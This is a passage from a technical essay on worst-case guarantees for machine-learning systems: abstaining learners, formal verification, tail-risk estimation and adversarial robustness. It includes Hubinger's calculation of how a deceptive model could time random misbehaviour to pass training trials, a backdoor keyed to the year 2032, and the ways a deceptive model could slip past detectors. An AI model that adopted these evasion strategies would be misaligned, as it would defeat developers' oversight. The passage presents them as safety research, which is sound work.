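None of these certificates covers inputs outside its set. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow any test input but let the learner abstain on some. Without this option, the learner couldn't guarantee a low error rate, because an attacker who found one error could submit it repeatedly. The guarantee also has to limit abstentions, because a learner that always abstained would make no errors but would be useless.

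Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any number of which an attacker may have replaced.

1. From a fixed class of possible rules, it picks a rule h that fits all the training examples.
2. It looks for another rule in the class that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.
3. It abstains wherever those two rules disagree.
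4. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule.

The limit on errors has a short proof. The correct rule belongs to the class and fits the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct rule would differ from h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Suppose there are n training examples and n test inputs. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm is wrong on at most a share ε of the batch and would abstain on at most a share ε of the original inputs that the attacker started from, where

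ε = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries in nine dimensions, d is 10, so with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, ε is about 6%. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training data, the rule h and the algorithm.

The share of the batch on which the algorithm abstains is at most ε plus the share that the attacker changed. In the example, if the attacker replaces 30% of the inputs, the algorithm abstains on at most 36%. When the test inputs come from a different distribution instead, the abstention rate is at most the rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, so the algorithm may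 abstain on every input if the test and training distributions don't overlap.

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the class contains the correct rule, and that this rule is the same in training and in use. The learner must also have the whole batch before deciding where to abstain. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of the examples, no algorithm can in general keep errors and abstentions below the order of √η. An unavoidable error rate of 1% can therefore lead to errors and abstentions on roughly 10% of examples.

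For large neural networks, d is enormous. If d is one million, the formula gives an ε above 100% unless there are more than about 50 million training examples. A low error rate can also still allow many errors. In the first example, the 6% limit allows 6,000 errors on 100,000 inputs. With 10 million inputs, the limit falls to 0.7%, but that allows 70,000 errors, and the theorem doesn't rule out a catastrophic one among them.

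*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) later gave a better guarantee for cases where the loss from abstaining is known. If an error counts as a loss of 1, an abstention counts as a loss of α, and the attacker corrupts a share γ of the test inputs, the average loss is at most γα plus a term of order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, the first term is 0.03. As the amount of data grows, the second term shrinks much faster than the square-root term in the earlier theorem.

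Whether a system can abstain without much harm depends on the task. A moderator can look at an image that a filter declined to judge, and under Christiano's standard doing nothing is usually acceptable. A car at full speed has neither option. The algorithm's need for a batch of inputs is another obstacle, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that a platform could run the algorithm once a day and flag suspicious images afterwards. That would be too late to prevent an irreversible action.

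### Attackers who leave the set

Real attackers need not keep their changes within a limit of 8/255. As evidence, Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that people who post banned explicit images get past detectors with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture. A certificate for invisible changes does not cover changes like these.

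Developers can choose sets of inputs that resemble what a system might encounter. In one group of competition tasks, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and tools check whether a classifier labels all of them correctly. The best tools settled all 72 tasks, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in eight. The slant can be easy to see, but someone had to think of it and train a generator to produce it.

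A system could also check whether each input belongs to a certified set and abstain if it doesn't. This works for the five numbers in the aircraft system, where the set is a range of values. It works badly for small neighbourhoods around test photographs, since practically no new photograph will fall inside one. Randomized smoothing avoids this by calculating a new certificate for each input and abstaining when the vote is too close. But nobody has labelled the new photograph, so the certificate shows only that nearby images get the same answer, and a wrong answer can be certified if the classifier is confident in it.

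### Human intentions have no formal specification

To prove that a network is correct, one must first "formalize correctness in a precise mathematical sense", as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) puts it. That is easy for "the label stays the same" and very hard for "the system never deceives its users". Christiano thought that developers might manage the complexity of networks by training them to be easy to verify. At first sight, the lack of a specification seemed to him more like an unsolvable problem. He proposed three ways around it but found none of them satisfactory alone.

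One approach is to use a slow but reliable model of the overseer's judgement as the specification. Developers would train this model, then verify that a fast system never does anything the model would classify as catastrophic. The slow model doesn't have to run when the fast system is in use, so it can be far more thorough than the system it checks. But if it fails to recognise an action as catastrophic, the verification won't rule that action out.

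Another approach is to build the specification in stages. Developers would start from a trusted model of one person answering questions, amplify it into a stronger overseer, and verify the next system against that overseer. They would still have to get the first model right, but Christiano hoped this would be easier because that model could be weak and might only have to handle a narrow range of questions.

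Christiano's last proposal doesn't need a specification in the usual sense. Proof methods can be seen as giving the adversary extra moves that no real input could produce. In the small network above, interval bounds allowed h₁ and h₂ to both be 0.4, which is impossible. If an adversary with these extra moves can't cause a failure, a real one can't either. Christiano suggested extending whatever judges real catastrophes to judge these impossible cases too, then training an adversary to look for failures among them. This is similar to the idea of searching over descriptions, and it would give statistical evidence rather than a proof.

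Shah objected that most verification methods need fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas human judgements are slow and expensive. He expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the resources needed for verification. He also thought the increase might be modest if the property was easy to satisfy and the task was hard to learn. The tasks in the 2026 competition don't test this, because people could write down the property directly in all of them.

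### What a guarantee cost a robot

Strict guarantees can make a system worse at its task. For *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. A network converts 541 distance readings from a laser scanner into one of seven movement commands. With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven test courses, but the researchers could construct readings that made the network output "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot.

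They then trained the network with interval bounds to guarantee that it would never choose a forward command when something was too close, and tried three versions of the guarantee.

| Readings on which the network must not go forward | Accuracy on new readings | Courses completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring readings under 20 cm, the rest within 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
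| One reading under 20 cm, the rest within 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One reading under 20 cm, the rest within 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The networks with the two milder guarantees failed only while driving forward, in situations close to the forbidden ones. Lechner and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that this kind of training tends to shift errors to inputs outside the guaranteed sets.

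The test was small, with seven courses and 2,705 training examples, and interval bounds are so loose that training may have sacrificed more performance than the guarantee required. For this particular property, a few lines of ordinary code could instead block forward commands whenever a relevant reading was under 20 centimetres. That would satisfy all three guarantees without retraining the network, and it would change the robot's behaviour only when something was that close. People can't write such code for properties they can't express in terms of the readings, and for those the loss of performance may be unavoidable.

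### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an ambitious use of verification that they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

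They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. The proof can show either that harm is impossible or that its probability is below some limit. The world model can allow for uncertainty by including many possible versions of the world. The system that does the reasoning can be too complicated for anyone to verify directly, as long as it produces plans or controllers simple enough to check.

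Some of the competition's tasks have this structure on a tiny scale. In one group, a network controls a small drone and another network predicts how the drone will move. The specification requires the drone to return to a stable state from anywhere in a stated region. The two best tools settled all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. In another group, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the specification limits how far they may violate the physical constraints on generators and lines. The winning tool settled 68 of the 69 tasks in this group.

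Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in 2024 that proofs about the physical world can't be as strong as proofs about software, because they depend on simplified models and incomplete measurements. He thought the threats that worry people most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model precisely enough. The drone's world model, for example, is a network trained to approximate the equations of motion, so the proofs establish stability only if the drone moves as that network predicts. A gust of wind that the model leaves out could still make it crash.

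Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. A drone model could include every wind up to a certain speed. But the more possibilities a model includes, the fewer actions it permits, and one that covered everything people might do in response to an AI system could rule out nearly every action. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as running a power grid, and least promising for a general assistant that talks to people.

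Verification tools, at least, seem to be getting easier to build. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second in the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,108 tasks in the main part, only 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. Easier development helps with the verifier, but people still have to judge whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification describes what they want.

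## Replacing "never" with a very small probability

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model avoids catastrophe on every input in a useful set. A weaker requirement allows some inputs to cause catastrophe, as long as they almost never come up. Developers choose a distribution D that describes which inputs x the system M will receive, and a catastrophe detector C that checks each output M(x). The tail risk is the probability that C fires on M(x) when x is drawn from D, and it must be below some very small number.

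### What failure-free testing shows

The obvious way to measure tail risk is to draw inputs from D and count failures. Suppose developers test a billion inputs and the detector flags none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000,000, or about e^(−1,000,000,000 p). This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3 in a billion, so the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. In general, N tests without a failure bound the rate at about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

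A system that fails 3 times in a billion will fail about 3,000 times in a trillion uses. To show that a system would average less than one failure in a trillion uses, the developers would need 3 trillion clean tests, three times the number of uses.

Hubinger makes a similar calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, but asks how likely the system is to fail at all. He starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of q, the probability of acceptable behaviour on one input, as equally likely. After m clean trials, the probability density of q is proportional to qᵐ. Averaging qⁿ over that density gives (m + 1)/(m + n + 1) as the probability that the next n uses are all clean, so the probability of at least one failure is

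n/(m + n + 1).

With a billion clean trials, this gives:

| Uses | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 99.9% |

The last figure depends on a uniform prior, which assumes that a system is as likely to fail on most inputs as on few, so it is not a forecast for any real system. Someone with good reason to think a system is safe would start from a more favourable prior, but that reason would have to come from something other than the tests.

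Hubinger also considers a deceptive system that can't tell training from use and misbehaves at random. It succeeds if it behaves well in all m training trials and then misbehaves at least once in n uses. If it behaves well on each input with probability q, its chance of success is qᵐ(1 − qⁿ), which is highest when qⁿ = m/(m + n). With a billion trials and a trillion uses, a system with the best q gets through the trials 99.3% of the time and then almost certainly misbehaves at least once. With only a million uses, a system with the best q is caught in the trials 63% of the time, and if it gets through, it has only a 0.1% chance of misbehaving in use.

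All these figures depend on the assumption that the test inputs and the inputs in deployment are independent draws from the same distribution. Hubinger doubts that developers could guarantee this, because the two sets of inputs would need to have no detectable differences, and a deceptive system would be looking for them.

### Estimating a probability without seeing a failure

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, proposed a way to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. The method analyses the network's weights to work out how often a combination of internal events would lead to a catastrophe. It is a form of relaxed adversarial training because it doesn't need an actual failing input.

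For example, suppose the system suggests engineering plans, and the detector fires only if a plan scores too high in 20 specific directions at once. For each direction, researchers find a feature inside the network that drives it, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each feature's frequency, but seeing all 20 active together by chance would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

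The estimate is this small almost entirely because it assumes the features are independent. If a single cause drives all 20 features, they are always active together and the true probability is 1 in 100. A much weaker dependence can also make the estimate far too low. Suppose the features are independent except on one input in a million, where some unusual topic activates all of them. The tail risk is then at least 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴. The correlation between any two features is still only about 0.0001, too small to detect in a test on a few thousand inputs.

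The Alignment Research Center thinks that even a rough estimate could expose a deceptive system. Catastrophic plans are complicated, so a harmless system is extremely unlikely to produce one by accident. A deceptive system produces them on purpose whenever it wrongly concludes that it is no longer in training. Even if it makes that mistake only once in a trillion inputs, its tail risk is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰, so an estimate could be off by many orders of magnitude and still distinguish it from a harmless system.

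This argument depends on the detector. By default, the Center would use a weaker but trusted AI system as the detector, which would have more time to examine each plan and could question the stronger system about it and run experiments. Like Christiano's slow model of an overseer's judgement, the detector wouldn't have to run while the stronger system is in use. If the detector has a small chance of recognising each kind of catastrophe, a good estimator can pick up that chance. But the estimated risk may be zero for a system that is certain to cause a catastrophe, if that system can devise one that the detector never recognises.

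### The Gaussian method on a small layer

The simplest version of the proposal approximates the activations at each layer by a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For example, the small network from the discussion of interval bounds has hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and output y = h₁ + h₂ − 1. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and a catastrophe occurs when y is above 7.

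1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0.
2. Each hidden unit turns negative values into 0. This gives it a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68, and the covariance is still 0.
3. The hidden units no longer follow a normal distribution, since each is exactly 0 half the time. The method replaces their distribution with a normal one that has the same means, variances and covariance.
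4. The output y then has a mean of 0.56 + 0.56 − 1 ≈ 0.13 and a variance of 1.36, so its standard deviation is 1.17.

The threshold of 7 is 5.9 standard deviations above the mean, which a normal variable exceeds about twice in a billion draws. The true probability is about 3 in 100,000, because when x₁ is above 4, both hidden units are almost always on, and y is then 2x₁ − 1, which is above 7. The method underestimates the risk by a factor of about 16,000, and 100,000 random samples would probably have found a failure.

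The error comes from step 3. The normal distribution that best fits a hidden unit's values overall fits the largest ones poorly, and those values cause the catastrophe. In a deep network, this mismatch can occur at every layer.

The method tracks covariances, so it can handle simple correlations between activations in the same layer, but it doesn't keep a record of how each layer computed its values. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a complicated function h that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern that looks random. One layer computes h(x) and passes it on along with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%, but an estimator that can't account for how h(x) depends on x treats the results as independent coin tosses and estimates 50%. If a catastrophe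 required 20 such matches with different functions, it would happen every time, but the estimate would be about one in a million.

The Center concluded that modelling one layer at a time is fundamentally flawed, and that an estimator has to detect when different layers repeat the same computation. It also acknowledged that none of its methods had yet beaten importance sampling, a well-known way to estimate rare events.

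### Rare outputs of small language models

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model fails only when two particular words appear in two particular places, and D independently puts each word in its place in 1 of every 10,000 inputs. The failure rate is 1 in 100 million. A tester can instead put each word in its place in 1 of every 10 inputs, so that 1 input in 100 fails. Each failing input is a million times as common as under D, so the tester counts it as one millionth of a failure. The estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, which matches the true failure rate.

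In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with methods that model activations. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight simple distributions of input text. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose a particular token and asked how often the model would rate it the most likely next token. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running each model on about 4 billion inputs. The methods under test were limited to computation equivalent to roughly 100,000 runs.

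"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two kinds of importance sampling. One samples individual input tokens more often if they seem to make the target token more likely, and the other changes an input step by step, favouring changes that make the target more likely. The best of the paper's other methods, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations for each input into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 100,000 real examples into 10 billion artificial ones. This treats the two parts as independent.

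Importance sampling did best, followed by the decomposition. Both beat ordinary sampling and a method that fitted a normal distribution. A year later, Hilton (2025) wrote in *Low probability estimation* that methods that search over inputs were still ahead.

That ranking depends partly on the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. When they repeated the comparison without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of zero. The decomposition never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

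Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each stage, nine stages reach a one-in-a-billion event. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The second comparison is probably more relevant to catastrophes, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger.

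The new method relies on a fitted model of the activations, so it can also be badly wrong if the fit is poor in the tails. All of these experiments concern a single token from a very small model, which is far simpler than a harmful plan from a large one.

### Results on random networks

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center narrowed its goal. Its paper *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network, that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. The explanation could be far too complicated for a person to follow. The Center calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. It expects an algorithm that always matched sampling to do much better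 than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, confirmed part of this for the simplest kind of network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method extends the Gaussian one by tracking higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a normal one. In the small layer above, these would capture the hidden units' longer tail on the high side.

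The test for rare events was to estimate how often an output would exceed 3 in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. The new method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. With that much computation, random sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained the best of the methods tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

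This is a real but narrow advance on the 2024 position. The advantage shrinks in deeper networks, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. More importantly, the method relies on the weights being random. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular higher-order departures from a normal distribution much more important, and the algorithm would need a specification of which ones to track. The Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would be to keep the estimate accurate through each step of training.

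If researchers found that step, developers could train a network directly against its estimated tail risk. Ordinary training can't teach a system to avoid a catastrophe that never occurs in the training data. An estimate from the weights could show that the catastrophe is possible, and training could then reduce its probability. Wu and colleagues tested a harmless version of this by training a small network to imitate another using only estimates. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

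Accurate estimation is also at least NP-hard in general, so the Alignment Research Center aims only for an estimate that takes into account all the information available during training. Suppose a system fails when its input solves a logic puzzle with 100 conditions, each of which a random input meets with probability 7/8. If someone made the puzzle at random, (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, is a sensible estimate of the probability of failure, even though nobody can check whether the puzzle has a solution. If training selected the puzzle because many inputs solve it, the estimate is far too low, but a record of training would reveal the selection.

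Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled that way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore recommends watching a network's structure form during training. The essay describes the work on turning structure into usable explanations as half-baked, and says the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

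### When someone else chooses the distribution

A perfect estimate of tail risk would still apply only to the distribution D. Hilton's example is another system triggered by a date, in this case 2032. Its probability of failure might be one in a trillion on documents from 2025 and close to 1 on documents from 2032.

The protection a small failure probability gives depends on how far the input distribution can shift. If the failure rate under D is p, and a new distribution makes no input more than k times as likely as before, the new failure rate is at most kp. With p at 10⁻¹² and k at 1,000, that is at most one in a billion. But an attacker who knows a failing prompt can send it every time. If that prompt had a probability of 10⁻¹² under D, k is 10¹² and the bound is 1, which allows the system to fail on every input.

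The Alignment Research Center responds by redefining D as the distribution of inputs produced by a red team's process for attacking a system. A red team is a group that developers employ to attack their own system. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the attacks that succeed, but an estimator could calculate how likely the process is to succeed even if it never has. If that probability is 10⁻¹² per attempt, attackers who use the same process a billion times have a 0.1% chance of success.

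In a talk, Hilton explained how this could work for the system that waits for 2032. A red team that writes fake news from 2032 will get details wrong, such as the name of the president, and the system may detect the errors. The team can instead fill in those details at random. With three such details, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, one document in a billion is convincing. The team would probably never produce that document, but an estimator might identify the system's three internal checks and determine that it misbehaves when all three are satisfied. The team could even specify inputs it has no way to produce, such as those that a cryptographic function turns into a long string of zeros.

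This makes the red team's job much easier, but the team still has to think of a process that could produce the failing input. The Center concedes that if a deceptive system expects to encounter a particular input, and the red team doesn't know about that input and can't generate it, the estimate will miss the danger. The Center hopes eventually to use the system's own knowledge of what it will encounter. Outside attackers pose a similar problem, because a new technique, such as the word-replacement tool in Redwood's experiment, produces a new distribution of inputs.

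Developers also need to learn what D looks like in ordinary use. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that they can do this by sampling, since no one can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for homework help. The Alignment Research Center argues that inputs and networks can be treated differently because training may have shaped the network to fool its developers, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so. That seems reasonable for homework questions, but not for prompts from attackers, who choose their inputs to defeat the developers' checks.

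### When a small failure rate is enough

Whether rare failures matter depends on how much harm one failure can do. In 2021, Christiano distinguished low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, from high-stakes settings, where even one might be disastrous. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a setting as low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Here ρ is the most harm a single decision can do compared with what an aligned system would have done, and k is the number of decisions a system makes before developers can retrain it.

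In such a setting, developers can keep training the system while it is in use. If their training objective is correct, they can keep the total loss over T decisions to the order of ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then of the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10 and developers retrain after every 1,000 decisions. An attacker who finds a failing input can cause at most $10,000 of damage before the next round of training, which can then include that input. A change in D therefore causes limited losses rather than a catastrophe, provided that the developers notice the failures and the retraining works.

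Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The agent can influence the world only through what leaves the data centre, and the resets make it harder to build up a plan over many sessions. Buhl and colleagues argue that under these conditions the developers can tolerate a small rate of bad answers. The argument is less convincing if the company relies on a single paper to decide whether a more powerful system is safe, because one false result could be very harmful.

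In a high-stakes setting, the failure rate must be low enough that even one failure is unlikely over the system's lifetime. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a trillion uses below 1%, the rate must be below about 10⁻¹⁴ per use. Testing alone would take about 300 trillion samples without a failure to establish that bound with 95% confidence, and the bound would hold only while inputs came from the same distribution as the test samples.

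An average failure rate also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. Hubinger points out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that a deceptive system may care more about some inputs than others and misbehave mainly on those. If a system handles a million routine requests for each one that gives it access to something dangerous, it can fail on every dangerous request and still have an average failure rate of about one in a million.

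## Do larger models and more training remove the failing inputs?

Training has made failing inputs harder to find in image classifiers, Go programs and language models, but researchers have kept finding some with new searches. If failing inputs did disappear as systems got better, every standard in this debate would be easier to meet. The impossibility arguments would also matter little in practice, because they would be about errors that well-trained models no longer make.

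### Image classifiers

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. In April 2026, its best network for small colour photographs in ten classes had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under the usual limit of 8/255 on the change in each colour value. The standard network discussed earlier has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training can therefore add nearly 74 points of robust accuracy while lowering ordinary accuracy by about one point.

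The table gives the best network from each year in which the record rose.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The record rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 points over the next four years. The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026.

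Even these figures may be too high. RobustBench tests each network with the same four attacks and lowers the score if someone later finds a stronger attack. One network scored 71.28% against the standard four, but a further attack reduced this to 64.20%. Another network's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the record-holding network and estimated how far the same approach could go. They applied adversarial training to networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, using between 5 million and 100 million artificial photographs. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect artificial photographs, the simplest one is

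loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Lower-quality photographs make E larger. Even with perfect ones, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Getting close to that ceiling would take a huge amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as their record network needed.

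An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong. It assumes that researchers keep using the same kind of network and training method, and the study shows that better choices help. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one point with the same amount of computation, by training a network with less than a third of the parameters on more images. Their result is good evidence that enlarging today's classifiers won't remove the failing inputs, but it can't rule out a better method.

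### Images that people also misread

A perfect score on this test may not be desirable, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that changing an image within the limit sometimes changes its correct label. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after an attack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, tried to label those images.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like an object of another class. The rest no longer clearly showed anything.

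Attacks on a standard network seldom change what a picture seems to show, since a faint pattern is enough to fool the network. A robust network ignores many such patterns, so an attacker has to change what the picture seems to show. On a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 can be enough to do that. If a photograph of a horse now looks like a deer to most people, a network that answers "deer" gives the same answer they would but is still marked wrong.

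| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates for people assume that they would correctly label every image the network got right. The 90.46% figure is close to the ceiling the formula predicts for networks, which suggests that invalid images are much of the reason for the ceiling. But there were few labellers, and all of them worked on the study, so the match could be partly luck.

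The attacks were also designed to fool the network. A search for images that fool a particular person might find many more, so 96.46% doesn't measure how robust people are.

With the invalid images removed, the network still misclassifies 1,902 images that people can read, about a fifth of the valid ones. The usual score therefore exaggerates how much the network disagrees with people, but most of the measured disagreement is real.

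### How many images a network calls a cat

Robust accuracy covers only images close to real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated the number of dimensions in which this set varies, using samples made by adjusting random noise, as described earlier.

One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variance of the samples along each of their main directions. If these variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the ratio is

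(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along one line. The other measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second nearest. It tends to underestimate the dimension when it is large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

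| Network and image size | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: photographs | Neighbour measure: network | Neighbour measure: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, 3,072 values | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| Most robust classifiers, 3,072 values | 250 | 10 | at least 150 | 24 |
| CLIP, 3,072 values | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, 150,528 values | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |

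The problem also occurs in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions rather than to choose from a fixed list of labels. The samples were images that matched a caption much more closely than real photographs usually do. The set of such images for a caption of random letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

These differences in dimension imply much larger differences in volume, because volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension had ten distinguishable settings, 10 dimensions would give ten billion combinations, while 3,060 would give 10³⁰⁶⁰. Salvatore and colleagues use the term "exponential misalignment" for this gap between the set of images a network would assign to a class and the set a person would.

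They also propose that it explains adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point, so a photograph of a dog is never far from the network's "cat" set. In a simplified model, each set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

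where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509, nearly the same as the expected squared distance of 512 between two random images. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, and about the same volume as the standard network's set, is at a squared distance of only about 50.

That is still a distance of about 7, while changes within the 8/255 limit have a length of at most 1.74. In the simplified model, then, more dimensions bring a set closer, but not necessarily within an attacker's reach. Real networks fit the pattern better. The measured squared distance from random noise was about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most.

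The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks from RobustBench and found this pattern, although none of the networks' developers had trained for it. A smaller comparison on larger photographs showed the same trend. But measured by participation ratio, even the most robust networks' sets had about 25 times as many dimensions as real photographs.

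The samples also changed as robustness increased. Every sample from a network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise, but a few from a network with 71% looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. These few came from the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions, with participation ratios between 80 and 140. Most samples from even the best networks still looked like noise to a person.

Some of the correlation may come from how the researchers took the samples, which started as random noise that varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny adjustment makes a network classify the noise as a cat with high confidence, the adjusted samples keep almost all of that variation, and the measured dimension is high. If the network requires a large adjustment, much of the variation disappears and the measured dimension is lower. The number of dimensions and the ease of fooling a network could therefore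 both reflect the same weakness, without one causing the other.

The comparison with people is also imperfect, because collected photographs of cats don't include everything a person would confidently call a cat, such as drawings or speckled photographs. The human set may therefore have more than 20 dimensions. But that wouldn't explain why networks accept noise as a cat. Their doing so is the clearest evidence that robust training hasn't brought their categories into line with ours. Developers could test the causal claim by training networks to have sets with fewer dimensions and checking whether they become harder to fool.

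### Three defences for a Go program

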